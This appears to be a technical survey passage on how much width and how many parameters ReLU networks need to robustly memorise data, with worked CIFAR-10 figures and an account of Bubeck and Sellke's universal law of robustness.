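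The argument needs only a lower bound on the projected lengths, whereas the ordinary Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma bounds them from both sides. It therefore works for every k, even k = 1, but introduces the factor N^(−2/k). *Generalized Dual Sudakov Minoration via Dimension Reduction* (2016) had already used a one-sided estimate of this kind in high-dimensional geometry, as a variant of the lemma.

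Egosi and colleagues build the network by projecting the data to k − 6 dimensions in the first layer and applying the full-width network to the result, which gives width k. They also halve the allowed radius so that the projected balls stay some distance apart and the depth stays of order Nk·log k.

Kim and colleagues use a shorter argument when k is at least of order ln N. It relies on a version of the ordinary lemma in which the map is an orthogonal projection. This projection keeps the centres at least (2/5)·√(k/d) times their original distance apart. Since the balls keep their radius, they stay disjoint for every ρ up to (2/5)·√(k/d).

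### A dataset that defeats every narrow first layer

For the lower bound, Egosi and colleagues construct a dataset on which any first layer of width k maps two inputs with different labels to the same vector. Such a layer maps a subspace of at least d − k dimensions to zero. This subspace shares at least a line through the origin with any subspace of k + 1 dimensions, because (d − k) + (k + 1) is greater than d. So the whole dataset can be placed in k + 1 dimensions.

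Half of the points have label 1 and lie on a sphere of radius r = √(2σδ) around the origin, close enough together that every point of the sphere is within σ of one of them. The other half have label 2 and lie on a larger sphere of radius r + δ, where every point is within r of one of them. Points with different labels are then at least δ apart.

The line that the layer maps to zero crosses the outer sphere, and a training point b with label 2 lies within r of the crossing, so the line contains a point v at distance exactly r from b. The difference b − v has length r, so it lies on the inner sphere, within σ of some training point with label 1. The inputs b and b − v differ by v, which the layer maps to zero, so the network gives them the same output, even though b has label 2 and b − v is in the ball of a point with label 1.

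In the plane, with k = 1 and σ/δ = 0.1, the inner circle needs 15 points and the outer circle 11. No network whose first layer has one neuron can robustly memorise these 26 points.

Covering the inner sphere in k + 1 dimensions takes on the order of (c·r/σ)^k points for some constant c, where r/σ = √(2δ/σ). N points are therefore enough when σ/δ is above a constant times N^(−2/k). The exponent is the same as in the robust lemma because N points have about N² differences, and both arguments rest on counting how many narrow cones around those differences are needed to cover every direction.

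### What the bounds give for CIFAR-10

The table evaluates both bounds for N = 50,000 and d = 3,072.

| σ/δ | ρ | Sufficient width, theorem | Sufficient width, sharper form in the proof | Widths ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.001 | 28 | 17 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 3,078 | 94 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 3,078 | 3,078 | 1 and 2 |

In the first row, 1/(8√(ed)) is 0.001368. At width 28, N^(−2/22) is 0.374, so the product of the two is 0.00051, just above 0.0005. At width 27, the product falls to 0.00049. Squaring the number of training points, to 2.5 billion, would raise the sufficient width only from 28 to 50.

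In the last row, the lower bound at width 2 is 2416/50,000 ≈ 0.048, which is below 0.15, so width 2 fails on some dataset. At width 3 the bound is 1.78, but σ/δ cannot reach 0.5, so the theorem rules out no feasible radius there. Ruling out width 3 at σ/δ = 0.15 would take about 2 million training points, and each further unit of width would take about 127 times as many. For the width-12 network of Vardi and colleagues, the theorem rules out no feasible radius until N exceeds 10²².

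The constant 2416 is so large because it has to hold for every k, and the estimate for covering a sphere is worst at k = 1. In the plane example, 26 points were enough, but the theorem requires 156. With the proof's estimate for k = 3, the bound also rules out width 3 at σ/δ = 0.15, but not width 4. Even if the constant were 1, the bound would rule out only widths up to 11.

The upper bound is loose as well. Even the sharper form of the small-width theorem does not cover σ/δ = 0.15, which leaves only the guarantee at the full width of 3,078. The shorter argument, by orthogonal projection to 450 dimensions, gives a much smaller width. Balls with different labels stay disjoint if the projection keeps more than 0.3 of the distance between their centres. By a tail bound of Sanjoy Dasgupta and Anupam Gupta, the probability that a random projection fails to do this for a given pair is below 10⁻¹¹.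 There are at most 1.25 billion pairs, so the probability that it fails for any of them is at most about 1%. A suitable projection therefore exists, and width 456 is enough. The simplified tail bound that Egosi and colleagues use in their own proof does not give this result, because it is useful only for projected lengths below 61% of the typical length, and the threshold here is 78%.

The lower bound also improves. Kim and colleagues prove that, for some dataset, the first layer needs at least ρ²·min(N − 1, d) neurons, which is 277 here. The width needed in the worst case at ρ = 0.30 is therefore between 277 and 456, a much narrower range than the 3 to 3,078 given by the two theorems of Egosi and colleagues. Their theorems describe how the width grows with N and are of little use for choosing the width of an actual network.

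### The remaining factor of √d

If we ignore the difference between k and k − 6, the largest radius the upper bound guarantees and the smallest radius the lower bound rules out differ by a factor of about 32,000·√d. In the sharper form, √d becomes √(d/k). Egosi and colleagues trace this factor to the robust lemma and leave open whether it is necessary. Their dataset uses only k + 1 dimensions, so the true limit might not depend on d.

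When N is larger than d, the first-layer bound of Kim and colleagues limits ρ to at most √(k/d). The robust lemma guarantees a radius proportional to the product of √(k/d) and N^(−2/k). Once k is at least ln N, the factor N^(−2/k) is at least 0.135, so the guarantee matches the limit up to a constant. For smaller k there is still a gap, because the known obstacles limit the radius only by the smaller of the two factors.

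Logarithmic width is therefore possible only at small radii. If ρ stays fixed as the dimension d grows, and N is larger than d, the width must grow in proportion to d.

### Why ℓ∞ robustness can still need width d

Yu and colleagues found that covering every feasible ℓ∞ radius requires width d. Their example is a dataset of the origin and the d unit vectors, which has separation 1 in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Networks narrower than d cannot robustly memorise it at ℓ∞ radii above 1/4. This is consistent with logarithmic width because Egosi and colleagues measure separation in ℓ2 even for ℓ∞ balls, so their results concern only radii below 1/(2√d), or about 0.009 for d = 3,072. Within that range, a width equal to a fixed fraction of d guarantees a fixed fraction of the largest radius. For example, width 1,542, about half of d, guarantees about a tenth of the largest radius.

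If separation is also measured in ℓ∞, as it was for CIFAR-10, the guarantee is weaker by a factor of √d. Even at width d + 5, the small-width theorem then reaches only ρ ≈ 0.0027, far below the usual 0.30. The full-width construction still works, and for ℓ∞ balls it needs only width d + 4, which is 3,076 for CIFAR-10. This is about a third as wide as the running-maximum network, but the depth rises from order N to order Nd. Egosi and colleagues note that width d + 1 is enough if the depth may grow exponentially with d. The smallest width that covers every feasible ℓ∞ radius is therefore d or d + 1.

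Yu and colleagues also showed that at any fixed ratio, some large enough dataset requires width d. This agrees with the factor N^(−2/k), which tends to zero for every fixed k as N grows. But when k is close to 3,072, N must reach about 10^1,500 training points before the factor falls to one tenth.

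## How many parameters each degree of robustness costs

Kim and colleagues bound the number of parameters for every ρ between 0 and 1. A bound on width alone does not determine this number, because a narrow network can be very deep. They can state both the upper and the lower bounds in terms of ρ because rescaling a dataset changes neither ρ nor the size of the network that fits it. Distances below are ℓ2 distances unless stated otherwise, and the running example uses ρ = 0.3.

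### Counting the zeros

Kim and colleagues count every entry of every weight matrix, including zeros, which greatly increases the parameter count of the running-maximum network of Yu and colleagues. The network's layers alternate between 3d + 1 and d + 2 neurons, so each training point adds two matrices with (3d + 1)(d + 2) entries each, or about 6d² entries in total. Almost all of these entries are zero. For example, copying the input from one layer to the next takes a d × d block with d ones and d² − d zeros.

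For CIFAR-10, the two matrices have 57 million entries per training image, and the whole network has about 2.8 trillion, of which only about 1.2 billion are nonzero. The network's parameter count is therefore of order Nd if only nonzero entries are counted and Nd² if all entries are. The version for ℓ2 balls has width of order d and, up to logarithmic factors, depth of order N, so it also has about Nd² entries.

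### The width of the first layer

The first lower bound reuses the dataset of N = d + 1 points consisting of the origin and the d unit vectors e₁, …, e_d, which have a different label from the origin. The dataset's ℓ2 separation is 1, so the robustness radius is μ = ρ/2.

Let W be the weight matrix of the first layer, with one row for each of its m neurons. The network gives the same output at x and x′ if Wx = Wx′, that is, if x − x′ lies in the null space of W. A robust memoriser must distinguish every point in the ball around e_j from every point in the ball around the origin. The differences between such points fill a ball of radius 2μ = ρ around e_j, and none of them may lie in the null space. Every e_j must therefore be at distance at least ρ from the null space.

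If m is small, the null space is too large for this. It has at least d − m dimensions, so it contains a subspace Z of exactly k = d − m dimensions. Let u₁, …, u_k be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span Z. The projection of e_j onto Z has squared length

(j-th entry of u₁)² + … + (j-th entry of u_k)².

Adding this up over all j gives the sum of all squared entries of the k vectors, which is k. The average over the d unit vectors is k/d, so at least one of them has a projection of squared length k/d or more. By Pythagoras, the squared distance of that vector from Z is at most 1 − k/d = m/d. Since this distance must be at least ρ, we get ρ² ≤ m/d, or

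m ≥ ρ²d.

In three dimensions, a single neuron that computes a + b − c from the input (a, b, c) maps the plane a + b = c to zero. Each of the three unit vectors is 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 from this plane. The network therefore fails at any ρ above 0.577, and no other weights for a single neuron do better.

Other values of N need small changes to the argument. If N − 1 is less than d, the dataset uses only N − 1 of the unit vectors, and the averaging takes place in the space they span. If N − 1 is greater than d, the dataset also includes 2e₁, 3e₁ and so on, with the same label as the unit vectors, which leaves the separation at 1. In every case the first layer needs at least ρ²·min(N − 1, d) neurons, and the same dataset works for every ρ.

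Each first-layer neuron has d weights and a bias. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, the bound requires at least 277 neurons at ρ = 0.3, which have 277 × 3,073 = 851,221 parameters. This figure does not depend on an unknown constant. The bound is trivial up to ρ = 1/√d ≈ 0.018, where it requires only one neuron, and it grows with ρ² to 3,072 neurons as ρ approaches 1.

If only nonzero weights count as parameters, the argument gives a much weaker bound. Suppose a layer of 280 neurons splits the 3,072 coordinates into groups of at most 11, and each neuron adds up one group. Every unit vector is then at least 1/√11 ≈ 0.302 from the layer's null space, so the layer passes the test at ρ = 0.3 with only 3,072 nonzero weights. No network can pass with fewer, because some coordinate would then have no nonzero weight, and the network would give the same output for that coordinate's unit vector as for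 the origin.

### More labels than training points

The second lower bound extends the earlier VC-dimension argument. When ρ is large, networks that robustly memorise every dataset of N points can shatter more than N points, because each training point also determines the output throughout the ball around it.

Let k be the largest whole number at most 1/(1 − ρ²), and give each of the unit vectors e₁, …, e_k a label, either + or −. Let p be the point whose first k coordinates are these labels, written as +1 or −1, and whose other coordinates are zero. The training set is p with label + and −p with label −. For example, if the labels are +, −, + in three dimensions, the training points are (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1).

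The two points are 2√k apart, so ε = √k. A unit vector with label + agrees with p in its own coordinate and differs from it by 1 in each of the other k − 1, so it is √(k − 1) away from p. The robustness radius is ρ√k, which is at least √(k − 1) because k was chosen so that ρ² ≥ 1 − 1/k. The unit vector therefore lies in the ball around p or on its boundary, and by continuity a robust memoriser gives it the label +. The same argument with −p shows that the memoriser gives the remaining unit vectors the label −, so the two training points determine all k labels.

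With N training points, we can repeat this in ⌊N/2⌋ places far from each other. Networks that robustly memorise every dataset of N points therefore shatter k·⌊N/2⌋ points. Their VC dimension is at most a constant times P², so P must be at least of order

√(N/(1 − ρ²)).

This improves on √N only when the balls nearly touch. The number k is 1 until ρ reaches 0.707, and it reaches 10 at ρ ≈ 0.949. It cannot exceed d, since there are only d unit vectors, and it reaches d at ρ = √(1 − 1/d), or 0.99984 for d = 3,072. For larger ρ, the bound stays at √(Nd), about 12,400 for CIFAR-10.

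Ruiqi Gao and colleagues in 2019 and Li and colleagues in 2022 proved a lower bound of order √(Nd), but only for ρ sufficiently close to 1, without saying how close. For all other ρ, the lower bound was √N, the same as for plain memorisation. Kim and colleagues fill in the bounds between these two and show that √(Nd) holds for ρ from √(1 − 1/d) upwards. They note that this method cannot give a bound above √(Nd), because a pair of training points fixes the labels of at most d unit vectors.

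Together, the two arguments show that P must be at least of order

(ρ²·min(N, d) + 1)·d + min{1/√(1 − ρ²), √d}·√N.

The proofs use two classes, but the result also holds for ten, because two more parameters can turn a ten-class network into one that separates a single class from the rest. For CIFAR-10, the first term of the bound is larger at every ρ. Ignoring constants, the second term would matter at small ρ only with more than d² ≈ 9.4 million images. However, if parameters equal to zero aren't counted, only the second term grows with ρ.

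### Robustness at no extra cost

At very small radii, robust memorisation needs the same order of parameters as plain memorisation. Kim and colleagues reuse the part of Vardi and colleagues' plain memoriser that looks up labels by code, but they round the input first so that every point in a ball gets the same code.

The first layer projects the data orthogonally to m dimensions, where m is of order ln N, and scales the result so that points with different labels are at least √m apart. The proof uses a scale factor of (11/9)·√d/ε, so a ball of radius ρε has a radius of at most about 1.22·ρ√d after this layer.

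The network then divides the m-dimensional space into cubes with sides of length 1. The diagonal of each cube is √m, so two points with different labels never share a cube. A ball could still cross a wall between cubes, so the next layer shifts the data to prevent this. In any one coordinate, the fractional parts of the N points divide a circle of length 1 into N gaps, and the largest gap is at least 1/N. If the walls go through the middle of this gap, they are at least 1/(2N) from every point. Rounding the shift to a limited number of bits still leaves a distance of 1/(3N). For ρ up to 1/(5N√d), the balls have a radius below 1/(4N), so each one fits inside a single cube.

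Each cube receives a number. If its lowest corner is (z₁, …, z_m), the number is

z₁R^(m−1) + z₂R^(m−2) + … + z_m,

where R is larger than any coordinate. The coordinates act as the digits of a number in base R. With m = 2 and R = 10, for example, the cube at (3, 5) has the number 35.

To find the corner, the network must round every coordinate down to a whole number. A ReLU network cannot jump from one whole number to the next, but it can climb a steep ramp just after each wall. Five neurons per layer and log₂ R layers are enough for one coordinate. The ramps do no harm if they fit into the space between the walls and the balls, which is at least 1/(3N) − 1/(4N) = 1/(12N) wide. (The proof makes the ramps 1/(4N) wide, which is slightly too wide, but narrower ones need only about two more bits of precision.)

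All inputs in a given ball now map to the same whole number, and the network of Vardi and colleagues uses about √N parameters to store a label for each of these numbers. The total, including the first layer, is of order √N + d parameters up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. The width is logarithmic in N, as in the networks of Egosi and colleagues.

The last stage only has to be correct at whole numbers, so other plain memorisers would work there. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, construct plain memorisers with adjustable width W and depth L. For N points in the unit ball that are at least δ apart and have C possible labels, W²L²·log W needs to be of order N·(log(1/δ) + log C). Using one of these networks could make the last stage shallower, but the number of parameters, about W²L, would then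 grow in proportion to W because W·L stays near √N.

For CIFAR-10, the range of ρ in which robustness needs no extra parameters ends at ρ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸. With colour values scaled to [0, 1], two images are at most √3,072 apart in ℓ2 distance, so the radius at this ρ is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶. An ordinary image file has 256 levels per colour value, and one level is about 2,000 times as large as this radius. An attacker who has to submit such a file could not make a change as small as the radius.

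### Groups of points, and an error that remains

Beyond the free range, the balls are too large for one shift to keep all of them away from the walls. A shift can still do this for a smaller group of points. With G points, the largest gap in each coordinate is at least 1/G, which leaves enough room if G is about 1/(5ρ√d). Kim and colleagues therefore divide the training set into N/G groups and build one subnetwork per group, each with its own shift and about √G parameters. The total is

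(N/G)·√G = N/√G ≈ N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2),

up to constants and logarithms. At the lower end of the range one group contains all N points, and the total is √N. At the upper end, ρ = 1/(5√d), each group has one point and the total is of order N. For CIFAR-10 this end is at ρ ≈ 0.0036.

A subnetwork outputs the right label in every cube that contains a ball from its own group, and 0 elsewhere. The full network takes the maximum over all subnetworks, as the network of Yu and colleagues does over training points. Balls from other groups may cross walls, but they cannot enter a cube that belongs to a point with a different label. The cube's point is at least 1/(3G) from each wall, so everything in the cube is within √m·(1 − 1/(3G)) of it, while a ball with another label begins at least √m − 1/(4G) away. With exact rounding, every subnetwork would therefore output either 0 or the right label, and the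 maximum would be correct.

However, ReLU networks are continuous, so the computed number changes along a ramp at each wall, and a ball that crosses the wall also crosses the ramp. Between the cubes (3, 5) and (4, 5), numbered 35 and 45, the computed number passes through every value from 35 to 45, including 40, the number of the cube (4, 0). If the group has a point with a different label in that cube, the subnetwork outputs the wrong label on a thin slice of the ball. If the wrong label is larger than the correct one, taking the maximum does not remove it.

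Steeper ramps make the slices thinner but never remove them. Kim and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result than robust memorisation for this range. For any η above 0, some network of the stated size gives the wrong output at a random point of each ball with probability below η. An attacker chooses the input and can look for the slices, so the robust training error could be close to 100% even when η is one in a billion.

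Threshold neurons, whose output can jump, would remove the error without changing the order of the parameter count. Because the balls are disjoint, some continuous function also has the right value on all of them, but it is hard to compute one with so few parameters. For exact robust memorisation by ReLU networks at these radii, the best of the upper bounds is of order N, up to logarithms. Kim and colleagues derive it from the construction of Egosi and colleagues.

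Each weight needs fewer bits as the number of parameters rises. In the free range, each weight needs on the order of √N bits, as in plain memorisation. In the middle range, it needs on the order of 1/(d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2)) bits, again up to logarithmic factors. In both ranges, the number of parameters times the number of bits per weight stays near N.

### Larger radii

When ρ exceeds 1/(5√d), a projection to about ln N dimensions no longer guarantees that balls with different labels stay disjoint. Kim and colleagues then project to m ≈ 9ρ²d dimensions instead. This keeps half the separation at 1.2ρε or more, while the balls keep their radius of ρε, so the ratio after the projection is at most 1/1.2 = 5/6. In m dimensions they use the ℓ2 network of Yu and colleagues, which has about N layers with on the order of m² entries each. The total is of order

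N·m² ≈ 81·N·d²·ρ⁴,

or Nd²ρ⁴ without the constant. This network has no error. From ρ = 1/3 upwards, 9ρ²d is at least d, so the proof leaves out the projection and uses the full network of order Nd². If zeros don't count, each layer has on the order of m parameters instead of m², and the total is Ndρ².

For ρ above 1/√d, the projection gives a bound that replaces the upper bound of Nd³ρ⁶ from the construction of Egosi and colleagues. The earlier bound reaches Nd² at ρ = d^(−1/6), which is 0.26 for CIFAR-10. At ρ = 0.3, the order of the new bound is lower than Nd² by a factor of 1/ρ⁴ ≈ 123.

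### The bounds for CIFAR-10 and the gaps between them

The table gives the bounds for N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. All figures include the d weights that connect the network to the input.

| ρ | All entries: necessary | All entries: sufficient | Nonzero only: necessary | Nonzero only: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,300 | 3,300 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
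| 10⁻⁵ | 3,300 | 4,200 (with error η) | 3,300 | 4,200 (with error η) |
| 0.0036 | 3,400 | 25,000 (with error η) | 3,300 | 25,000 (with error η) |
| 0.3 | 850,000 | 3.8 × 10⁹ | 3,300 | 1.4 × 10⁷ |
| 0.99 | 9.3 × 10⁶ | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 4,700 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |

At ρ = 0.3, the number of parameters needed in the worst case is between about 8.5 × 10⁵ and 3.8 × 10⁹. Before the work of Kim and colleagues, the bounds were about 3,300 and 4.7 × 10¹¹.

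The upper figure only shows how the bound scales. The constant of 81 alone would raise it to 3.1 × 10¹¹. The proof also projects to at least 600·ln N ≈ 6,500 dimensions, which is more than CIFAR-10 has, so here it uses the network of order Nd² instead. The previous section showed that some projection to 450 dimensions keeps the balls disjoint at ρ = 0.3. With N layers of 450² entries, this sharper estimate suggests a network of order 10¹⁰ parameters, again before constants and logarithms.

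For N larger than d, the upper and lower bounds on width are both of order ρ²d, up to logarithmic factors. The bounds on the total number of parameters differ by a factor of Nρ², or 4,500 in the example, because the lower bound includes only one layer, while the upper bound includes about N layers of that width. Closing the gap would require proving that many layers must be wide, or finding a network that needs a wide layer only at the start.

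In the middle range, the lower bound stays near √N + d while the upper bound rises to order N. Kim and colleagues do not close either gap. Yang and Yang's results concern plain memorisation and do not narrow them.

The upper and lower bounds are closer when the data have more dimensions than points. When d is larger than N, the construction takes about Ndρ² parameters in the first layer and N³ρ⁴ in the rest. The first term matches the lower bound, and it dominates once d exceeds ρ²N². In their conference abstract, Kim and colleagues make the stronger claim that the bounds are tight, up to logarithms, for every ρ whenever d is comparable to N or larger. CIFAR-10 falls outside this case because it has about 16 times as many images as dimensions.

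The figures for ρ = 0.3 are also relevant to ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, where the measured ratio is about 0.30. The lower bound of 851,221 parameters still holds, because the origin and the unit vectors are also 1 apart in ℓ∞ and an ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius. The upper bounds cover a smaller range of ρ, because an ℓ∞ ball fits only into an ℓ2 ball with √d times its radius. This divides every threshold by √d, so the results stop at ρ = 1/√d ≈ 0.018. Above that, the running-maximum network is still available, but it has 2.8 trillion entries.

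## How many parameters a smooth fit to noisy data needs

The output of a robust memoriser can change very steeply between the balls. A smooth fit must have a small Lipschitz constant everywhere, which can take many more parameters. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj conjectured that if a network with one hidden layer of k neurons fits n typical data points, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(n/k). Each neuron has about d weights, so the network has about p = kd parameters and the bound equals √(nd/p). About n/d neurons are enough for plain memorisation, but the Lipschitz constant would then be at least of order √d. To keep it from growing with d, the network would need about n neurons and nd parameters.

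Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version of this conjecture for almost any class of functions with p parameters, including deep networks. They write n for the number of training points, which is N above, and measure distances in the ℓ2 norm.

### The theorem

The training samples are independent draws from one distribution, and the labels y_i are numbers between −1 and 1. Let g(x) be the average label at input x, and let z_i = y_i − g(x_i) be the noise in the i-th label. The noise level σ² is the variance of the label at a given input, averaged over all inputs. For example, if the true labels are ±1 and annotators flip 3.3% of them at random, then σ² = 4 × 0.033 × 0.967 ≈ 0.13. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites 3.3% as an estimate of the error rate in widely used datasets and gives it as a reason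 to study noisy labels.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The noise level σ² is above zero.
- The distribution of the inputs satisfies a condition called isoperimetry, or is a mixture of a few distributions that do.
- The p parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.

With high probability over the draw of the training data, every function f in the class with a mean squared training error of at most σ² − γ then satisfies

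Lip(f) ≥ (γ/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to a constant and logarithmic factors.

The function g has a training error of about σ², so a function with a lower error must have fitted some of the noise. For an exact fit, γ equals σ², so the factor γ/σ equals σ, which is about 0.36 when 3.3% of the labels are flipped and 1 when the labels are coin flips. Without noise, no such bound could hold, because the class might contain a smooth function that is right everywhere. The bound also doesn't apply to a network whose training stops before its error falls below the noise level.

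### Isoperimetry

A distribution in d dimensions satisfies isoperimetry with constant c if every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L obeys

P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for every t ≥ 0,

where E f is the mean of f. Smooth functions are therefore almost constant on such data, and the more so the higher the dimension. For d = 3,072, c = 1 and L = 1, the function differs from its mean by 0.1 or more on fewer than one input in two million.

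The term "isoperimetry" comes from geometry, where an isoperimetric inequality bounds the volume of a region by its surface area. In high dimension, such an inequality implies that almost every point lies close to any region of substantial probability. This holds, for example, for a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/d in each of its d coordinates and for the uniform distribution on a sphere of radius 1.

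Photographs of cats and trucks probably don't satisfy isoperimetry as a whole, since a smooth function might take one value on most cats and another on most trucks. The theorem therefore allows mixtures in which each part satisfies isoperimetry separately. It also covers data on some curved surfaces of lower dimension, and d is then the dimension of the surface. For data that satisfy only a weaker condition, a Poincaré inequality, Bubeck and Sellke say their method would give a bound of order n√d/p.

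### One function, then all functions

The proof starts with a single function f, chosen before anyone draws the data. Suppose the labels are coin flips and f has Lipschitz constant L. The mean of f is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, say −1. To output −1 at some input, f must differ from its mean by at least 1 there, which has probability at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)). About half of the training points have the label −1, so the probability that f fits them all is at most about

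exp(−nd/(4cL²)).

For L = 10 and c = 1, one point has a probability of at most 4 × 10⁻⁷, and 25,000 points together have a probability of about 10^(−159,000).

By the union bound, the probability that at least one function in a class of M fits the data is at most M·exp(−nd/(4cL²)), which is tiny unless L is at least of order √(nd/log M).

Networks with real-valued parameters form an infinite class, but the proof can make it finite by rounding the parameters to a grid. If the parameters lie in a region of diameter W, and moving them a distance s changes the output by at most Js, then a grid of (1 + 60WJ/γ)^p points is fine enough. The logarithm of the number of points is p times a logarithmic factor, which gives the bound √(nd/p).

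Real labels are not coin flips, so the full proof needs one more step. Expanding the square gives

(1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² = (1/n) Σ z_i² + (2/n) Σ z_i g(x_i) − (2/n) Σ z_i f(x_i) + (1/n) Σ (g(x_i) − f(x_i))².

On the right, the first term is close to σ², the second is close to zero and the last is never negative. For the total to be σ² − γ or less, f must correlate with the noise, with the average of z_i f(x_i) being about γ/2 or more. The proof uses γ/4 to leave room for chance variation.

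A smooth function fixed in advance is unlikely to correlate strongly with the noise. By isoperimetry, f(x_i) equals the mean of f plus a deviation of order L/√d. The mean multiplied by the noise averages to about zero. The probability that the deviations multiplied by the noise average γ/8 or more is at most 2·exp(−γ²nd/(10⁴cL²)). The bound for the whole class then follows as before. For a mixture, the proof subtracts the mean of f over each component separately.

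For a network of depth D, the logarithmic factor grows in proportion to D, so the bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)). If a bound B is known for the product of the layers' norms, log B replaces D. Weights that are always equal, as in convolutional networks, count as one parameter. If only s of the p parameters are nonzero, s replaces p, up to a factor of log p. Parameters equal to zero are therefore left out of the count in this law, whereas Kim and colleagues include them.

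### Why n(d + 1) parameters are enough

Random points on a sphere in high dimension are far apart. With n polynomial in d, all pairs are at least 1 apart with probability close to 1. Bubeck and Sellke place a bump at each training point, multiply it by the label and add up the results:

f(x) = Σ y_i · b(‖x − x_i‖), with b(0) = 1 and b(a) = 0 for a ≥ 1.

All the other bumps are zero at x_i, so f(x_i) = y_i. If, for example, b falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/2, the bumps don't overlap and the Lipschitz constant is at most 2. The function depends on d coordinates and one label per training point, so it has n(d + 1) parameters, which is 153,650,000 for CIFAR-10.

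With fewer parameters, the same idea works if the points are first projected to p/n dimensions. The projection shrinks the distances between them to about √(p/(nd)) of their original size, so the bumps have to be narrower and the Lipschitz constant rises to order √(nd/p). The construction works for p down to about n log n, and over this range it matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

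### Why the parameters must be bounded

A single real number can hold any amount of information, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of what a network can fit unless the parameters are limited in size. Bubeck and Sellke show this with a three-layer network that has only one adjustable parameter. The signs of the d coordinates divide the sphere into 2^d cells, which can be labelled ±1 in 2^(2^d) ways, and the parameter selects one of these labellings. If n is at most 2^d/100, most training points are alone in their cells, and some value of the parameter fits at least three quarters of n random labels.

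The Lipschitz constant of this network is of order d^(3/2) for any number of points n. With p = 1, the formula would require √(nd), which is larger once n exceeds d². The parameter has to range up to 2^(2^d), and the network uses a very complicated activation function that nobody has written down. It is not known whether ReLU networks can do the same. The original conjecture for one hidden layer doesn't limit the weights, so it also remains open.

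### CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. A network with 11 million parameters, about the size of the widely used ResNet-18, would have a Lipschitz constant of at least

√(153,600,000 / 11,000,000) ≈ 3.7.

This figure leaves out the constants, which matter here. With 32-bit parameters there are at most 2^(32p) different networks, so log M is about 22p, and the simple argument for coin-flip labels gives only L ≥ 0.4 at c = 1. Any function that outputs both +1 and −1 on a sphere of radius 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, since no two points are more than 2 apart. The argument gives a stronger bound than this only for networks with fewer than about 1.7 million parameters. The full theorem also requires 10⁴·k·log(8k/δ) ≤ nγ² for a mixture of k parts and a failure probability of δ. With ten parts, one per class, and δ = 0.01, n would have to be at least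 about 900,000 even at the largest possible γ.

Even taken at face value, a Lipschitz constant of 3.7 leaves room for robustness. It applies to inputs at a typical distance of 1 from their mean. If each colour value varies by about 0.25 around its average, which is roughly right for CIFAR-10, the original images lie about 14 from the mean image. With labels of ±1, the constant then guarantees that changing an original image by less than about 3.7 in ℓ2 distance can't flip its predicted label. The usual ℓ∞ attack moves an image by at most 1.74 in ℓ2 distance.

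Bubeck and Sellke also make estimates for two other datasets, in a discussion they call "highly speculative in nature". For MNIST, which has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, they look at 2018 experiments by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. Accuracy on test images under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke replace the 784 pixels with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, because images fill only a small part of the space of pixel values. The law then predicts between 1 and 10 million parameters, whereas the old rule of one parameter per training example would predict tens of thousands.

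ImageNet has 14 million images with about 200,000 values each. Assuming an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000, "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust model needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Networks previously trained for robustness on ImageNet had 10⁸ to 10⁹. The paper suggests that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because the networks are too small.

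The result depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would give only 560 million parameters, a size existing networks had already reached. They argue that data packed into a small region can behave as if it had a higher dimension, but they don't calculate how much higher. The experiments also measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, whereas the law concerns training error and ℓ2 smoothness.

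### Arbitrary data distributions

Wu and colleagues drop isoperimetry and assume only that the inputs lie in the unit ball of some norm. An L-Lipschitz function varies by at most 2L on such a ball, so it satisfies a tail bound of the same form as under isoperimetry but without the factor d. The rest of the proof then shows that the Lipschitz constant is at least of order γ√(n/p).

This bound is much less informative than it looks. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, point out that Hoeffding's inequality gives a tail bound for every function with values between −1 and 1, smooth or not. In a unit ball, a tail bound without the factor d improves on Hoeffding's only when the Lipschitz constant L is below 1. If the formula of Wu and colleagues gives a Lipschitz constant above 1, then p is so small compared with n that, by Hoeffding's inequality, the class almost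 certainly contains no function that fits the noise. Any function that outputs both +1 and −1 on the ball already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.

Wu and colleagues conclude that p of order n might be enough for a smooth fit. Their lower bound doesn't show this, and the stronger bound of Bubeck and Sellke rules it out when the data are isoperimetric and the network's parameters are bounded. Wu and colleagues also call their bound tight, because Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had constructed networks with a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/p). That construction is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's bound only if p is the number of neurons. Each neuron has about d weights, which accounts for the missing factor of √d.

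Their second theorem, which makes no assumption about parameters, shows that any function whose training error is at least γ below the noise level σ² has a Lipschitz constant of at least order γ·n^(1/d). Test error can't be lower than σ², so the training and test errors of such a function differ by at least γ. In d dimensions, an L-Lipschitz function is roughly determined by its values on a grid of order L^d points. With many more samples than that, the training and test errors nearly agree for all L-Lipschitz functions, so a gap of γ requires L to be at least of order n^(1/d). This order is the best possible, because n points can be at least n^(−1/d) apart, and for any labels on such points, some function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2n^(1/d) fits them.

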